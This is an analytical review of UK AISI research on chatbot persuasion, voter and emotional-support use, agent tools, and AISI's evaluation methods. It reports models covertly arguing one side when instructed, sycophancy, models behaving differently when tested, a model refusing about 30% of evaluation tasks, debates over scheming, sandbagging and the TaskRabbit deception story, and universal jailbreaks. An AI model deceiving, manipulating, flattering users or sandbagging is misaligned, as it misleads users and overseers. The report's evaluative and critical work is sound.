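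The 2026 study followed people for longer. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reached 2,782 participants, about two-thirds of the people in the three experiments on opinions, five to ten months after their conversations. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance. It suggests that one conversation has a small lasting effect, but nobody has yet established whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up.

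### How voters used chatbots

AISI studied how commonly voters used chatbots for politics and whether this left them misinformed. The study, *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), combined a survey with randomised trials. Most of the nine researchers worked at AISI, and one worked at Anthropic, which sells a chatbot.

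The survey covered nearly 2,500 UK voters. Of those who used chatbots, 32% reported using one to research election topics in the week before the July 2024 general election. That is 13% of all eligible voters, which implies that about 41% of eligible voters used chatbots. In a simple random sample of this size, the margin of error on the 13% would be little more than one percentage point. Faulty memory is probably a bigger source of error. The 13% includes everyone who looked something up, whether or not it affected their vote.

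In the trials, some participants researched political issues with a chatbot and others searched the web themselves. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, and AISI reported that the gains were almost identical. The *Trends Report* does not give their size or a margin of error, so readers cannot judge how large a difference the trials might have missed. It does cite other studies that found chatbots increase belief in misinformation, and it treats the question as open.

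The trials compared chatbots with web search, which also turns up errors and slanted material, so the result shows only that chatbots were about as good as a common alternative. That is the right comparison for deciding whether chatbots leave voters worse informed than before, provided that people would otherwise have searched the web. Chatbots probably inform people who would otherwise have read nothing, but they may leave people who would have asked an election official worse informed.

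### Why the two studies are compatible

AISI found that the chatbots in the *Science* study, which were instructed to argue for one side and hide that aim, strongly influenced political opinions. In the voter study, where people used chatbots to find information, it found that chatbots informed them as well as a web search did. These findings are compatible, because a chatbot can be expected to behave differently when told to persuade than when answering questions fairly.

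The studies also measured different outcomes, agreement with a policy in the *Science* study and belief in true and false statements in the trials. A conversation can affect both. Someone who hears ten accurate arguments for a policy and none against it will know more afterwards and may well support the policy more. The trials' result on knowledge therefore does not rule out a change in political opinions.

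The two results do not conflict, because AISI did not find that ordinary chatbots push people towards false beliefs in the way that persuasive ones push them towards a policy. But the *Trends Report* goes too far when it suggests that better persuasive abilities have "not yet manifested in increased real-world belief in misinformation". The trials measured what people learned from research they did for an experiment, and the survey measured how many people used chatbots, not what they came to believe.

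Together, the studies allow a rough estimate of scale. If 13% of voters each had one conversation with a chatbot that moved them ten points in the same direction, the average opinion across all voters would shift by 1.3 points. If 40% of the effect remained a month later, the shift would then be about half a point. Ordinary use should cause smaller shifts, since most chatbots are not instructed to argue for one side. A campaign that reached many more people, or reached the same people often, could have a larger effect.

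Ordinary chatbots may still influence opinions without anyone intending it. Hackenburg and colleagues cite two studies of this, including one by Yousefi and Madsen on chatbots that had no instructions to persuade. Chatbots may also leave people more certain of what they already think, because models tend to be sycophantic, agreeing with users or telling them what they want to hear. AISI's April 2026 study *Ask Don't Tell* found that the way a user words a message affects how sycophantic the model is. As its title suggests, asking about a policy is more likely to get a straight answer than stating an opinion on it.

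### Objections to the persuasion experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues raise several of the main objections themselves in the *Science* paper, including that people who join paid online studies are not typical of the public. They reply that weighting the results to match the UK population by age, sex and education made almost no difference, and that earlier experiments found similar patterns in paid online participants and representative samples. They accept that the absolute effects may not carry over to the public, but expect the ranking of the levers to hold. This is a reasonable defence of the ranking, but weighting cannot correct for any unusual willingness among participants to discuss politics with a stranger or a machine, which could affect the size of every effect.

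A more serious problem is getting people's attention outside an experiment. Participants were paid and had to pass a short writing test to take part. The researchers point out that participants could collect their fee after two exchanges but continued for an average of seven. This shows that they were willing to continue once they had started, but not that they would have started without payment. The researchers acknowledge this problem and call it perhaps the most important limit on the use of persuasive AI in practice. People may be least willing to have the long, fact-filled conversations that are most persuasive.

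Participants might also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The control group does not remove this risk, because people who had just heard an argument for a policy could guess the study's purpose more easily than people who had talked about cats. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues reply that a wish to please the researchers can't easily explain an effect that lasted months. This is a good argument that the lasting part of the effect was genuine, but it does not show how much of the much larger immediate effect was.

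Each conversation in these experiments argued for one position, and participants did not then hear the opposing case, as voters in an election would. Two equally persuasive chatbots might largely cancel each other out, or voters might side with whichever spoke last. The experiments did not test this. The researchers write that the overall effect on society depends on what AI persuasion replaces, and they leave that question to future work.

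An experiment on presidential candidates instead of policies found a smaller effect. It was published in *Nature* on the same day as the *Science* study and involved some of the same researchers. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. In the *Science* study, people who initially disagreed with a policy moved 15.2 points on average. Most voters in a presidential election already know a lot about the candidates and have firm views of them, which may make them harder to persuade. SiliconANGLE's *Studies find AI chatbots have the persuasive power to change political opinions* (2025) reports that the *Nature* researchers also tested chatbots during the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and found that the chatbots could strengthen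 people's existing preferences and sometimes change them.

### Evidence from 2026

The 2026 experiments compared newer models with human persuaders, and the results support the *Science* findings. Across 18,978 conversations, models were more persuasive than ordinary people by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, and the elite debaters even after coaching. No individual human persuader did reliably better than the models' average. In a test of donations, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with a model gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked with a professional fundraiser. About four and a half months later, neither group was detectably more generous than the control group.

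AISI funded these experiments and several of the same researchers ran them, so they are not an independent replication. The conversations were in writing and between strangers, and participants did not know whether their partner was human. A canvasser at the door or a trusted friend might be more persuasive than the people in the study.

*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an independent study of people's political conversations with AI systems, is more informative about ordinary use. It found that 89.5% of requests were for information, writing or help with documents. Many of the conversations concerned public services, taxes or courts rather than elections. These findings support the view that long political arguments with a chatbot are unusual outside experiments, although information that a user asks for can still influence their opinion.

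The voter survey is now more than two years old, and chatbot use has grown since. About half of US adults used chatbots in June 2026, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew figures in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026). But ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that only a small proportion of American voters knowingly turn to chatbots for political information, though ISD expects the number to grow. People also encounter AI-written material unknowingly, through journalists, campaigns and social media, and a survey of chatbot use would miss that.

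Chatbots' answers look much worse in recent tests than in AISI's trials. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check* reports that the testing company Forum AI assessed more than 12,500 answers from four popular chatbots. It puts the chance of a material flaw in an answer about the US midterm elections at 90%. Flaws included factual errors, a clear partisan lean and citations to foreign state-controlled media. The article's author is one of the experts working with Forum AI. CyberScoop's *AI is getting better at election facts* is less critical and reports that chatbots now avoid some of the obvious mistakes of earlier models but give a less complete picture than state and local sources.

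These findings do not overturn AISI's result, because an answer can contain a flaw and still leave its reader better informed. Forum AI judged the answers themselves, while AISI compared what people believed after using a chatbot with what they learned from a web search. But AISI's trials covered selected UK political issues, so they are weak evidence about practical questions such as where to vote, on which one wrong detail could stop someone from voting.

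In December 2025, AISI saw little evidence that anyone was using conversational AI for malicious persuasion on a large scale. By autumn 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues cited reports of AI exchanging written messages with voters and others on behalf of political campaigns and covert influence operations. Those reports show that people are trying this, but not how many voters reply, keep reading or change their minds.

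## Surveys and usage records

Besides surveying voters, AISI has studied everyday use of AI through forum posts, public lists of software and a survey on emotional support.

### How many people turn to AI for emotional support

In spring 2025 AISI asked 2,028 UK adults how often in the past year they had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction, with seven possible answers from "Every day" to "Never". AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that 33% had used AI for these purposes at least once, 8% weekly and 4% daily. It did not make clear whether the 8% includes the 4%, but either way most of the 33% did so less than once a week.

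The 33% covers very different kinds of use, from asking ChatGPT for comfort once after a bad day to talking to an AI partner every night. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports that 68% of those who had used AI in any of these ways had used a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT, and 5% had used a dedicated companion app. Users of companion apps therefore made up less than 2% of all respondents.

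The figure of "a third" is easy to misread as a much stronger finding. eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025) applied it to therapy, which was not one of the three uses in the question. The summary of the *Trends Report* also wrongly rounds the share up to "over a third".

AISI called the survey census-representative because its sample matched the UK population on age, gender and race. A simple random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, but the respondents came from Prolific, the same paid research platform as in the persuasion experiments, and had signed up for a study in which they would talk to an AI for a month. People who avoid AI may have been less likely to join, and matching on those traits does not correct for that. The 33% figure may therefore be too high for the whole population, because heavy users of AI were 11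 times as likely as others to have used it for emotional or social purposes. Some respondents may also have been too embarrassed to admit such use, which would lower the figure. The survey left out teenagers.

An independent survey from July 2026, *Large Language Models in the UK* by Enock and Margetts, found that 31% of regular users turned to language models for personal and emotional support, such as talking through problems. This is close to AISI's 33%, but AISI's figure is a share of all respondents, while the 31% covers only people who used a model at least weekly. If half of adults were regular users, 31% of them would be only about 16% of adults. Both surveys found that emotional use is common, but the two figures do not confirm each other. Neither survey shows whether this use harms people.

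### AISI's trials of emotional dependence

The *Trends Report* mentions that AISI ran large randomised trials on this subject but gives no results. Kirk and colleagues published the main results the same month. The 2,028 people surveyed were the recruits for a four-week trial, and they answered the questions before it began.

Participants talked to one of Meta's Llama models for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers varied how hard the model tried to build a relationship, using a steering vector, which is a set of numbers added to the model's internal activity as it writes. At high settings the model joked, claimed to have feelings and showed a personal interest in the user. At low settings it was cold and formal. A written instruction could have produced similar behaviour, but users can often talk a model out of following one. The steering vector kept working when the researchers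 tested it against such attempts. They also randomly assigned participants to discuss either personal and emotional topics or UK policy.

Participants at first rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth conversation the difference had shrunk to four points. People with warm models were also sadder when the week's conversations ended, a sign of attachment. This gap averaged six points over the month and grew slightly over time. The table shows the effects on some other measures, on the same scale.

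| Measure | Warm model compared with cold | Emotional topics compared with political |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the model understood them | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relied on the model | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Felt comfortable sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Expected to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

On three of these four measures, the topic mattered more than the model's warmth. Users can start relying on a chatbot even if it isn't a companion app. This is relevant to the survey because most people who turn to AI for support use a general-purpose chatbot. General-purpose models are also fairly warm. Attachment peaked at a warmth setting of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, and Kirk and colleagues put the typical model released in 2025 at about 0.3.

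Despite this attachment, four weeks with a warm model had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being compared with four weeks with a cold one. The estimated difference in emotional health was zero, with a confidence interval of 0.05 standard deviations either way, so a large average effect is very unlikely. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed politics. Kirk and colleagues suspect that the emotional group missed out on a benefit rather than suffered harm, because only the politics group improved relative to people in a separate trial who had just one conversation. The researchers did not assign people at random between the two trials, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

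The four-week trial is good evidence about the effects of warmth and topic. Because everyone in it talked to an AI, it cannot show whether people would have been better off without the conversations.

The paper's most worrying finding is that 23% of participants showed "signals of dependency formation", meaning they grew sadder at parting from the model while liking it less. Warm models produced about four percentage points more cases than cold ones, or one extra case for every 23 people. Combining a warm model with emotional topics produced one extra case for every 11 people, compared with having neither. The label overstates what was measured, because the main analysis counted only the direction of each person's trend, so a small drift was enough. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. This is evidence of mild attachment in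 some people, not of clinical addiction.

The trial also provides little evidence about the heaviest users. Only 4% of the sample, or about 80 people, already used AI daily for emotional or social purposes, and a serious problem in a few of them would barely affect the average.

In a second AISI trial, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK participants each had a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and the rest discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed personal topics said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 60% of the hobbies group. The rate stayed above 60% even for advice that an automated grader rated as high-stakes. Those who had discussed personal topics felt slightly worse than the hobbies group straight after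 the conversation, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up.

Participants may have exaggerated how much advice they followed, since nobody checked. The trial also used a filter to block harmful replies, without which 22 participants would have received at least one. The results show that ordinary users readily act on a chatbot's personal advice, but they do not show that unfiltered advice is safe, or what happens to people in crisis who talk to a chatbot for hours.

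### Forum posts during an outage

AISI's evidence of more severe distress comes from a Reddit forum with about 2.5 million members, devoted to Character.AI, a popular companion service. Members normally wrote about 33 posts an hour. During an outage on 10 June 2025, they wrote roughly 1,000 an hour, and negative posts increased sharply. Many posts written during outages described what AISI classed as symptoms of withdrawal, such as anxiety, depression and restlessness. Some people said they were losing sleep or neglecting their responsibilities, and others asked for support.

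Users do not choose when a service fails, so the timing is good evidence that the outage caused the surge. But people also rush online to complain when a game or a bank's app stops working, so much of the surge could be explained without emotional dependence. AISI did not compare the forum with those of other services or report what share of the posts described withdrawal.

People who post during an outage are not representative of users in general. Frequent users are the most likely to be online when the service fails, and upset users have the most reason to post, while those who don't mind the outage leave no record. Even if each of the 1,000 posts in an hour came from a different person, the posters would make up only one in 2,500 forum members. Some may also have been joking or exaggerating. The posts show that some people describe real distress when they lose access to a companion, but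 not how common that distress is or how long it lasts.

*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) examined 318 posts from the same forum by people who gave their age as 13 to 17. It found similar accounts, including some of withdrawal and relapse. Character.AI allowed users as young as 13 at the time, so the study covers a group that AISI's survey missed. Like the outage study, it is weakened by self-selection, because teenagers without a problem have little reason to post.

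A survey of users avoids some of this bias. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots altogether. Many users can evidently stop, but it is unclear from this figure how hard they found it. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, which the study links to spending less time with other people. Nearly two-thirds of the original group did not return for the second survey, and the researchers' statistical correction for this may not have removed all the bias.

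*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes another year-long study, of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and this use may have made them lonelier. Both studies followed people who chose how much to use AI, so an illness or a breakup could have led some to use it more and also to feel worse. AISI's randomised trials are stronger evidence about cause and effect. But a four-week trial of the general public would not detect harm that takes a year to develop, or that mainly affects people who seek out a companion. The year-long studies are a good reason not to treat AISI's null result as proof that long-term use is harmless.

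### Tools built for AI agents

AISI has also used public records to study the tools people build for AI agents, such as programs that read a calendar or send a payment. Developers often package these tools as MCP servers, which follow a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol, so any compatible agent can use them. Many of these servers appear in public directories, where AISI can count them.

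For the *Trends Report*, AISI found more than 1,000 finance-related servers among 27,899 listings. It used a language model to sort them into five levels of autonomy based on their descriptions and tools, and people checked the results. Servers at the top two levels let an agent carry out actions as well as read and analyse data. Their share of new finance servers grew between December 2024 and July 2025, and rose most sharply in the last month.

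AISI took this as a sign that people are increasingly entrusting agents with "high-stakes activities such as asset transfers". The records do not establish that, because they show only what developers offered, and AISI acknowledged that it had not checked whether the servers could do what their publishers claimed. A listed server may have no users, and a bank's private system would not appear in a public directory even if it moved large sums.

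The next analysis measured use separately, by counting downloads. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026, as part of a collaboration between AISI and the Bank of England. According to AISI's summary of the work, *How are AI Agents used?*, tools for software development and IT made up 67% of published tools but 90% of downloads. Finance and business management accounted for 14% of published tools but at most 10% of downloads, since all other fields combined made up only that share.

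Tools that let an agent act, for example by running code or controlling a web browser, rose from 24% to 65% of downloads in 16 months, a change that a count of published tools could miss. General-purpose tools for open settings such as the web rose from 41% to 50%. This is fairly good evidence that developers are giving agents more freedom to act, mostly in software work.

The evidence of a shift towards payments is weaker. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later, and many of them handle cryptocurrency, where a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse. That 26-fold increase is smaller than the rise in the total number of published tools, which was about 35-fold over roughly the same period. The comparison is rough because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools, but it gives no sign that payments became a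 larger part of what developers offered. Publishing a tool has also become much easier. AISI detected that AI had helped make 55% of new servers in January 2026, up from 6% a year earlier, so the number of tools can grow faster than demand for them.

Downloads are only a rough measure of use. A developer may download a tool and never run it, or install one payment tool that makes thousands of transfers. The figures also depend heavily on a download service with mostly Western users, which AISI thinks may explain why China accounted for only about 5% of downloads of action tools. Neither analysis recorded losses or accidents, so they show that the opportunity for harm is growing but not how much harm has occurred. Measuring how often agents move money, and how often they make mistakes doing so, would require transaction records.

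Even the number of published tools depends on where researchers look. The AI company Cohere (2026) collected 696,291 tools from seven directories in May 2026, about four times as many as Stein had found up to February. Stein used only two sources, the code-sharing site GitHub and the directory Smithery, so the difference reflects wider coverage as well as three months of growth.

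## Objections to the institute's methods

Some of the most detailed criticism of AISI's methods comes from its own staff, who have published several papers on how tests of AI models can go wrong. Outside critics have focused on what such tests can prove and on AISI's dependence on the companies whose models it tests.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body, examined tests of AI models in general in *Under the radar?* (2024). Its researchers reviewed the literature and spoke to model developers, testing companies, academics and civil society groups. They found that tests are useful but cannot show on their own whether a product built on a model is safe, according to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*. *Elliot Jones on the Importance and Current Limitations of AI Testing* (Frazier, Jones and Patja, 2024) discusses why such tests may take some time to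 become as robust as people hope.

AISI does not dispute this. Its staff wrote in 2024 that a full assessment would always combine question sets with other methods, such as longer tasks or randomised trials. The objection therefore applies mainly to people who treat a good result as proof of safety. The Ada Lovelace Institute has since called AISI's work "world-leading", according to *Britain sets AI safety standards*, an article from the American think tank CEPA.

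### Unnamed models and secret tasks

Nobody outside AISI and the companies can check most of the figures in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, because AISI pooled its results, named no model or company, and withheld the details of its high-risk tasks. An outsider who doubts a biology score cannot put the same questions to the same model, and a customer cannot find out which model's safeguards failed in ten minutes in the 40-fold safeguards comparison.

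AISI withheld the task details to prevent misuse, and secrecy also keeps the questions out of models' training data, which can make a test unfair. It had less reason to withhold the models' names. Naming the model with the weakest safeguards could send attackers to it, at least until the developer fixes the problem, but naming the models behind a two-year-old score on software tasks would carry little risk. AISI said it wanted to show broad trends rather than compare companies, but readers also need the names to judge a trend, for example to see whether a jump came from one company or several.

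AISI has partly addressed this objection by naming the models in most of its hacking reports since April 2026. Companies have continued to cooperate, so AISI probably didn't need to keep the models anonymous to maintain its access.

Because the models are anonymous, readers also can't correct for a problem with the dates. AISI plotted each model at its original release date, but for some models released before 2025 it had tested later versions. A model released in March 2024 and tested after an October update would appear in March with its October score. AISI acknowledges that this could make progress look slower than it was.

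AISI has responded to objections about reproducibility mainly by publishing its software. It released Inspect, its system for running tests, in 2024. It later added dozens of ready-made tests and, in June 2026, more of the software behind its own evaluations. CAISI runs its evaluations on Inspect, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes use it too.

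Outsiders can use Inspect to run the same kind of test as AISI, but they do not have the private tasks behind AISI's figures. CEPA therefore goes too far in suggesting that AISI publishes its methods and findings on Inspect. Joint tests with CAISI are closer to an independent check, because a second government body sees how the work is done.

Detailed results can be as useful to readers as software. Readers could spot the conflicting hacking scores in the 2024 joint report on o1 only because the report included a full breakdown.

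### What AISI chooses to publish

AISI decides which results to publish and when. The UK government presented the *Trends Report* as a "clear, authoritative picture" that would cut through hype, but readers cannot judge how representative it is without knowing what AISI left out. Publishing mostly surprising results would make progress look faster than it was, while withholding the most dangerous results for security reasons would make the risks look smaller than they were. The published figures do not show whether AISI did either.

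Official summaries can also distort the findings. The UK government claimed in its press release that "No models in AISI's tests showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour". The report itself stated only that there was not yet evidence of models spontaneously sandbagging or trying to replicate themselves. It also mentioned a few cases in which models noticed they were being tested and acted differently.

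AISI shares unpublished findings with the government and the relevant developers, who can act on them. This is a reasonable policy for a security body, but it doesn't help outsiders assess AISI's public claims. AISI could help them by recording each planned test in a register in advance and publishing the register once the model was public. Outsiders could then see which results were missing without learning anything about the dangerous tasks.

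### Lines that can only rise

The charts in the *Trends Report* use lines that track the best score so far. Such a line stays level when a new model does worse than an earlier one, so it can never fall. These invented scores show the effect:

| Model, in order of release | Score | Best so far |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% |
| B | 45% | 45% |
| C | 38% | 45% |
| D | 41% | 45% |
| E | 52% | 52% |
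| F | 44% | 52% |

Models C, D and F all scored below the best model before them, and F did slightly worse than B, which came out four releases earlier. The line still climbs from 30% to 52%, which looks like progress with a pause in the middle.

Chance can also push the line up. Suppose five models each have a true score of 50%, and each measured score has a standard error of five percentage points. The highest measured score would be about 56% on average. With ten such models it would be about 58%, even though no model was better than the first.

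UK AISI found in 2026 that newer models fall behind older ones on some tasks, so a line showing the best score so far is a poor guide to how new models in general compare with old ones. It is still a sensible way to show what a malicious user could do with the best model available, because a disappointing new model does not remove the better old one. A company can withdraw an old model if it is closed, but not if its weights are open. Chance can't plausibly explain the largest rises, such as the one from less than 5% to more than 60% on self-replication tasks, but a small step near the end of a line could easily be noise.

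### Expert baselines and automated graders

AISI's findings that models beat experts depend on how well it measured the experts. In May 2024, only two or three specialists answered each question. The *Trends Report* does not state how many people set its baselines, and AISI calculated its error bars from the models' scores alone.

A different group of experts could change the size of the models' lead considerably. If another group had averaged 45% in biology instead of 38%, the best model's lead would have been about 35% instead of 60%. The model would still have been ahead, so the finding that models beat the experts on these questions is more reliable than the 60% figure. AISI could largely answer this objection by publishing the number of experts and the spread of their scores.

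Automated graders can distort the comparison further. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), an AISI paper, lists biases that others have found in such graders, some of which favour answers from the same model, machine-written text over human writing, or longer answers. If one grader marks both the models and the experts, a preference for machine-written text would exaggerate the models' lead. Progress would also be exaggerated if the grader prefers long answers and newer models write more.

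Dubois and colleagues propose a statistical framework that separates the influences on a mark. In simplified form:

mark = overall average + effect of the grader + effect of the model + any favouritism by that grader towards that model

People and automated graders mark the same answers, and the researchers estimate each component of the scores with its uncertainty. This lets them distinguish a grader that is consistently too strict, which is easy to correct, from one that marks erratically. A single measure of agreement, such as the Krippendorff's alpha that AISI reported for its question sets in 2024, does not separate the two. In one example, alpha was below zero, which suggests severe disagreement, but it rose substantially once the researchers removed each grader's general tendency to mark high or low.

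The paper's examples all use simulated data, so it explains how to check a grader but does not show how reliable AISI's own graders are. Five months later, AISI cited the paper in the *Trends Report* and wrote that validating graders remained "a significant focus". AISI used two models to grade the laboratory protocols in that report, which could reduce the effect of either model's bias, but it did not name the models or give their error rates.

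In principle, the framework is a good response to the objection, but AISI needs to publish the results of applying it. The problem matters most in chemistry and biology, where graders have to judge long written answers, and hardly affects capture-the-flag tasks, which need no such judgement.

### Error bars

AISI's error bars in the *Trends Report* are probably too narrow. For each model, AISI calculated the success rate on every task and then used the standard formula for the uncertainty of an average:

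standard error = *s* / √*n*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the success rates and *n* is the number of tasks. The formula treats the tasks as independent, but a model that has learned to break one kind of encryption will probably do well on every task that requires breaking it. Several similar tasks therefore provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

If a test has 70 tasks and the standard deviation of the task scores, *s*, is 40 percentage points, the standard error is about 4.8 points and the 95% interval extends about nine points either side of the score. If the tasks come in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between results in the same group, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, and the interval widens to about 16 points either side. A ten-point difference between two models would then be much less convincing.

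AISI already had a better method, HiBayES, which it introduced in spring 2025. HiBayES accounts for how attempts are grouped into tasks and tasks into broader subjects. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), a study by outside academics, explains that HiBayES estimates all the levels together, so the estimate for a subject with few results draws partly on results from the others. It produces a range of plausible values instead of a single score. The study compares HiBayES with a simpler correction, from a report by Miller for Anthropic, that adjusts the error bars when tasks are related.

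The academics also point out that neither method explicitly models how often each kind of task comes up in real use. Both assume that the test data reflect this frequency, so better error bars would not show whether AISI had chosen representative tasks.

AISI used the simple formula in the *Trends Report* even though it had introduced HiBayES several months earlier. That July, Dubois and colleagues had also warned that standard confidence intervals often understate uncertainty when data are limited. AISI's advice not to read too much into small differences is sound, but readers need realistic error bars to know which differences are small. The choice of formula matters little for the report's main findings, because scores there rose many times over.

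In 2026 AISI released another statistical tool, optstop, for deciding how long to keep testing. According to AISI, it continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. This should reduce the uncertainty caused by too few attempts, but it cannot correct for a narrow choice of tasks.

### Scores that may be too low

AISI's results may also understate what models can do. Elicitation means trying different prompts, tools and scaffolds to get the best performance from a model. The institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using five to twenty times the computing power in training would. A malicious user with time to experiment might therefore get much more from a model than a hurried tester did.

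For *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, AISI staff examined 6,390 records from the institute's own hacking tests, in which nine anonymous models attempted 71 tasks ten times each. The models came from two developers and were released between February 2024 and May 2025. One model refused to engage in about 30% of its attempts. It typically entered its refusal into the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times across all 710 attempts. AISI called this a "serious fault" because it could not tell whether the model could solve tasks it had never tried.

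Other models gave up less obviously. They declared a task impossible, asked the user for more information or wrote long farewell messages, and then stopped using their tools. Two models that could reason at length before answering hardly did so, even though AISI had set their reasoning to "high". Any of these problems could lower the score of a model that was capable of doing the task. AISI did not establish which problems would have gone away with better prompts or a different scaffold.

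It is reassuring that AISI found these faults, but they cast doubt on any earlier results that nobody had checked in the same way. AISI now makes such checks easier with Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for searching transcripts. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, reports that AISI built the tool with Meridian Labs and that CAISI contributed to a joint paper on how to use such tools. AISI advises testers to compare a sample of the automated results with human judgements, and to use several human judges where the question is subjective. In October 2026 AISI added Transect, which helps testers follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript.

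AISI's July 2025 elicitation protocol is a checklist for its own staff. They are supposed to set a suitable baseline, run a pilot study, fix obvious failures and record both successful and unsuccessful experiments. The checklist helps only if staff can follow it, and they often lack the time or access to do so.

AISI has made more progress on token budgets. It tests leading models at several budgets and is trying to work out how large a budget must be before more tokens stop revealing new abilities. It found that no model could complete The Last Ones, its simulated company network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. On HealthBench, a public set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

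This largely answers the objection for AISI's newer hacking results, but its older scores are best read as minimum estimates of ability. Errors that lower scores do not reliably cancel out errors that raise them. A generous grader might inflate a chemistry score while a poor scaffold lowers a hacking score, so readers have to consider each result separately.

### AISI's critique of research on scheming

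AISI staff have also criticised the evidence for scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues goals that people did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Those projects produced famous anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

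The twelve AISI researchers argue that many scheming studies rely on anecdotes, and that many lack a hypothesis and a proper control condition. They also argue that those running the studies often have no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and that they describe the results in terms that imply human beliefs and intentions.

Summerfield and colleagues criticise the widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied to him to get past a test designed to block bots. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had browsed the web for the model. They also criticise a study in which a model was instructed to give wrong answers, and which presented those answers as a warning about sandbagging.

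They do not rule out scheming, and they call for better research because the risk might be serious. They recommend that researchers report how often a behaviour occurs as well as describing examples. They also note that much of the research appears in blog posts and that, as far as they could see, none of the main studies they examined had been peer reviewed.

AISI's later work meets some of these standards. Its supply-chain simulations included thousands of runs and tested clearer instructions, which makes them much stronger evidence than an anecdote. But critics can still object that contrived situations reveal little about ordinary behaviour. AISI researchers also applied the phrase "motivated reasoning" to Claude Mythos 5, and it carries the human associations that Summerfield and colleagues warn about.

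### Dependence on the companies

AISI reports receiving £66 million per financial year from the government, but it depends on the companies it tests for early access to models and for versions with the safeguards switched off. It advertises "close collaborations" that give it privileged access to how companies develop their models. This dependence gives AISI a reason to avoid offending the companies.

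AISI has published results that are embarrassing for its partners, including universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested and attacks on outsiders by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. This is good evidence that companies cannot simply veto such results. It is weaker evidence that they have no influence, because nobody outside AISI can see what it decided not to publish.

AISI's access to new models is fragile because it depends on the goodwill of the American government as well as the companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who consider AISI highly effective, report that in September 2026 the White House asked leading companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days.

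If AISI lost this access, it could still test public models without special permission, as it did when it attacked safeguards in 2024. But it would lose the chance to find problems before release, and the public versions' safeguards would make dangerous abilities harder to measure.

*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that voluntary cooperation also does not guarantee that a company will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when AISI and a company disagree about safety. Better statistics and open-source tools cannot solve these problems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that giving AISI a legal right to access models would require legislation.

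## How AI developers used the findings

AISI cannot block a release or require a fix, so its findings make a model safer only if the developer acts on them. The best public evidence of this is a statement from the company or AISI that a particular finding led to a particular change. Many developers publish a system card describing each new model's tests and safeguards. A card that cites an AISI result is weaker evidence, because a company can report a result without acting on it. A company that only calls AISI's work useful has given no evidence of a change.

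AISI sent the detailed results of its May 2024 tests privately to each developer and kept the models anonymous. Outsiders do not know whose model each finding concerned, so they cannot match later improvements to the findings or tell how many weaknesses, if any, the developers fixed.

### Repairs that companies have described

The clearest accounts of developers making fixes date from September 2025, when AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote about their work together. OpenAI reported that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, mainly in its protections against biological misuse. It said some had led to engineering fixes, some to changes in policy enforcement, and some to further training of its monitoring programs. Anthropic described a universal jailbreak that had led it to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack.

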